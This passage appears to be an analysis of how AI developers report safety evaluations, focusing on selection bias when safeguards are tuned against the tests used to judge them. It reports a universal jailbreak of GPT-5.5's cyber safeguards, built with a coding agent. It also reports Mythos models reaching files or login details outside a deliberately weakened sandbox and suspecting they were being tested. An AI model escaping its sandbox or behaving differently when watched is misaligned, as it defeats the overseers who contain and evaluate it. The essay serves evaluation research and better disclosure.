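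Both co-authors also said that the alignment assessment was not a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. The main reason for thinking Opus 4 could not cause a catastrophe was that it wasn't capable enough. Others on the forum were not reassured, because a company without a good method for testing weaker models may not have one in time for stronger models.

Anthropic has since given its alignment assessments more weight. In a talk titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic researcher said the company called its report on sabotage by Opus 4 a "risk report" because "safety case" implies a level of rigour that AI safety hasn't reached. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". The assessment is one of four reasons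 it gives, and the others concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, and the particular training that the models received. An assessment that supports a claim like this should come with a record of which tests shaped the model.

### Current reports on safeguards

Developers now routinely test throughout training. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies are investing in tests for use during development as well as before launch. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind combines them with manual red-teaming. A final pass rate from any of these companies may therefore follow many earlier test runs.

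Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, calls the model's cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to those on the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests in early testing, and that the company considers the safeguards as robust as before.

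A developer that loosens a classifier this much without weakening it has probably tried several settings. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know how many settings the developer tried and whether the attacks used to choose between them were also used as evidence of robustness. The reader also needs to know the baseline, because if each release only has to match the previous one within the margin of error, small losses can add up, as in the simulations of medical software updates.

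Opus 5.5 scored worse than Opus 5 on some published tests, which is mildly reassuring because it means Anthropic did not keep tuning until every score improved. It gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In long conversations, it did worse on surveillance and influence operations, and as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These lower scores are probably not much inflated, but they don't show whether Anthropic tuned more heavily against the tests on which the model improved.

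Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. With so many scenarios, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. Whether it carries over to other situations depends partly on whether the training included similar scenarios. The new models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

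A developer may well use an outside test only once, but outside tests often cover a different version of the model from the one released. The AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. METR's result is therefore a cautious estimate of the released model's research ability, but it is weak evidence about the released safeguards. If outside testers report their findings in time for the developer to act on them, their tests also become part of the tuning.

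OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that reused the same bypass across many requests and over long conversations. The jailbreak worked on a set of malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. This result shows that the safeguards had a weakness, however many configurations OpenAI had tried before. A pass would have been harder to interpret, because a reader would want to know whether OpenAI had also tuned the safeguards on those requests.

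Companies sometimes disclose which tests influenced training, at least for tests of ability. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had wrongly described the model's training data for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The company had trained on a mixture of the public training and test sets, not only the public training set. It replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. A similar note beside each safeguard score would show readers which tests had guided the safeguard's development.

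The study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues shows that full disclosure is practical. The team reported the number of methods, the feedback the agents saw and each test's role in choosing the winners, which is enough for an outsider to estimate the bias from selection.

### What reporting guidance asks for

OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, is addressed to outside evaluators and separates tests of capability, tests of safeguards and comparisons between systems. For a claim that a safeguard is robust, OpenAI asks the report to cover:

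- how the evaluators characterised the behaviour or attack they were testing against
- which safeguard configuration they tested
- how they tried to draw out the strongest attack, and with what software
- how much budget or effort they allowed

These recommendations cover the final test well and would prevent many of the unfair comparisons between attack success rates. They don't include how many earlier safeguard configurations the developer tried. The recommended budget details include "attempts/retries", but these are attempts within the evaluation. A report could therefore state that testers made 10,000 attempts on a safeguard and omit that it was the 80th version the developer had run against the same attacks.

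OpenAI asks evaluators to check for contamination, which occurs when test questions or close variants appear in the training data. This check would detect that a developer had trained on the failed prompts if the evaluators can see enough of the training data or get the model to reproduce the prompts. It would not detect that a developer had changed a threshold a hundred times in response to the score. Outside evaluators also can't report the number of attempts unless the developer tells them.

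Anthropic published advice on safety evaluations on November 13, 2026. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, checking AI graders against human experts, and documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. Rerunning the same prompts won't reveal an inflated score, because the tuned safeguard will pass them again. Uncertainty intervals also don't correct for selection unless the developer adjusts them for the number of attempts.

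The NAAIMES guide comes closer to what a reader needs because it includes a record of every change and an untouched evaluation set, but it doesn't cover safeguards. Logging every access to the test data, as the FDA recommends for radiology software, is easier than counting configurations, because developers could argue over whether two thresholds on one classifier are one configuration or two, but not over how often someone ran the test.

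A company could disclose how it tested a safeguard in a few sentences. For example, it might report that it ran its 500-prompt test 140 times, that its engineers saw every score and read the failed prompts from 30 of the runs, and that the released configuration failed on 4 prompts. It might add that it then ran 1,000 unseen prompts once and had 6 failures. A reader could then disregard the 0.8% failure rate from the first test and use the result on unseen prompts, which supports a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate.

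Companies have little incentive to disclose how many attempts they made. One that reports 140 runs will look worse than a competitor that reports only a pass rate, even if the competitor ran its test 500 times. Singh and colleagues therefore wanted the Arena's organisers to publish every score from every company, which would remove the advantage of not disclosing attempts.
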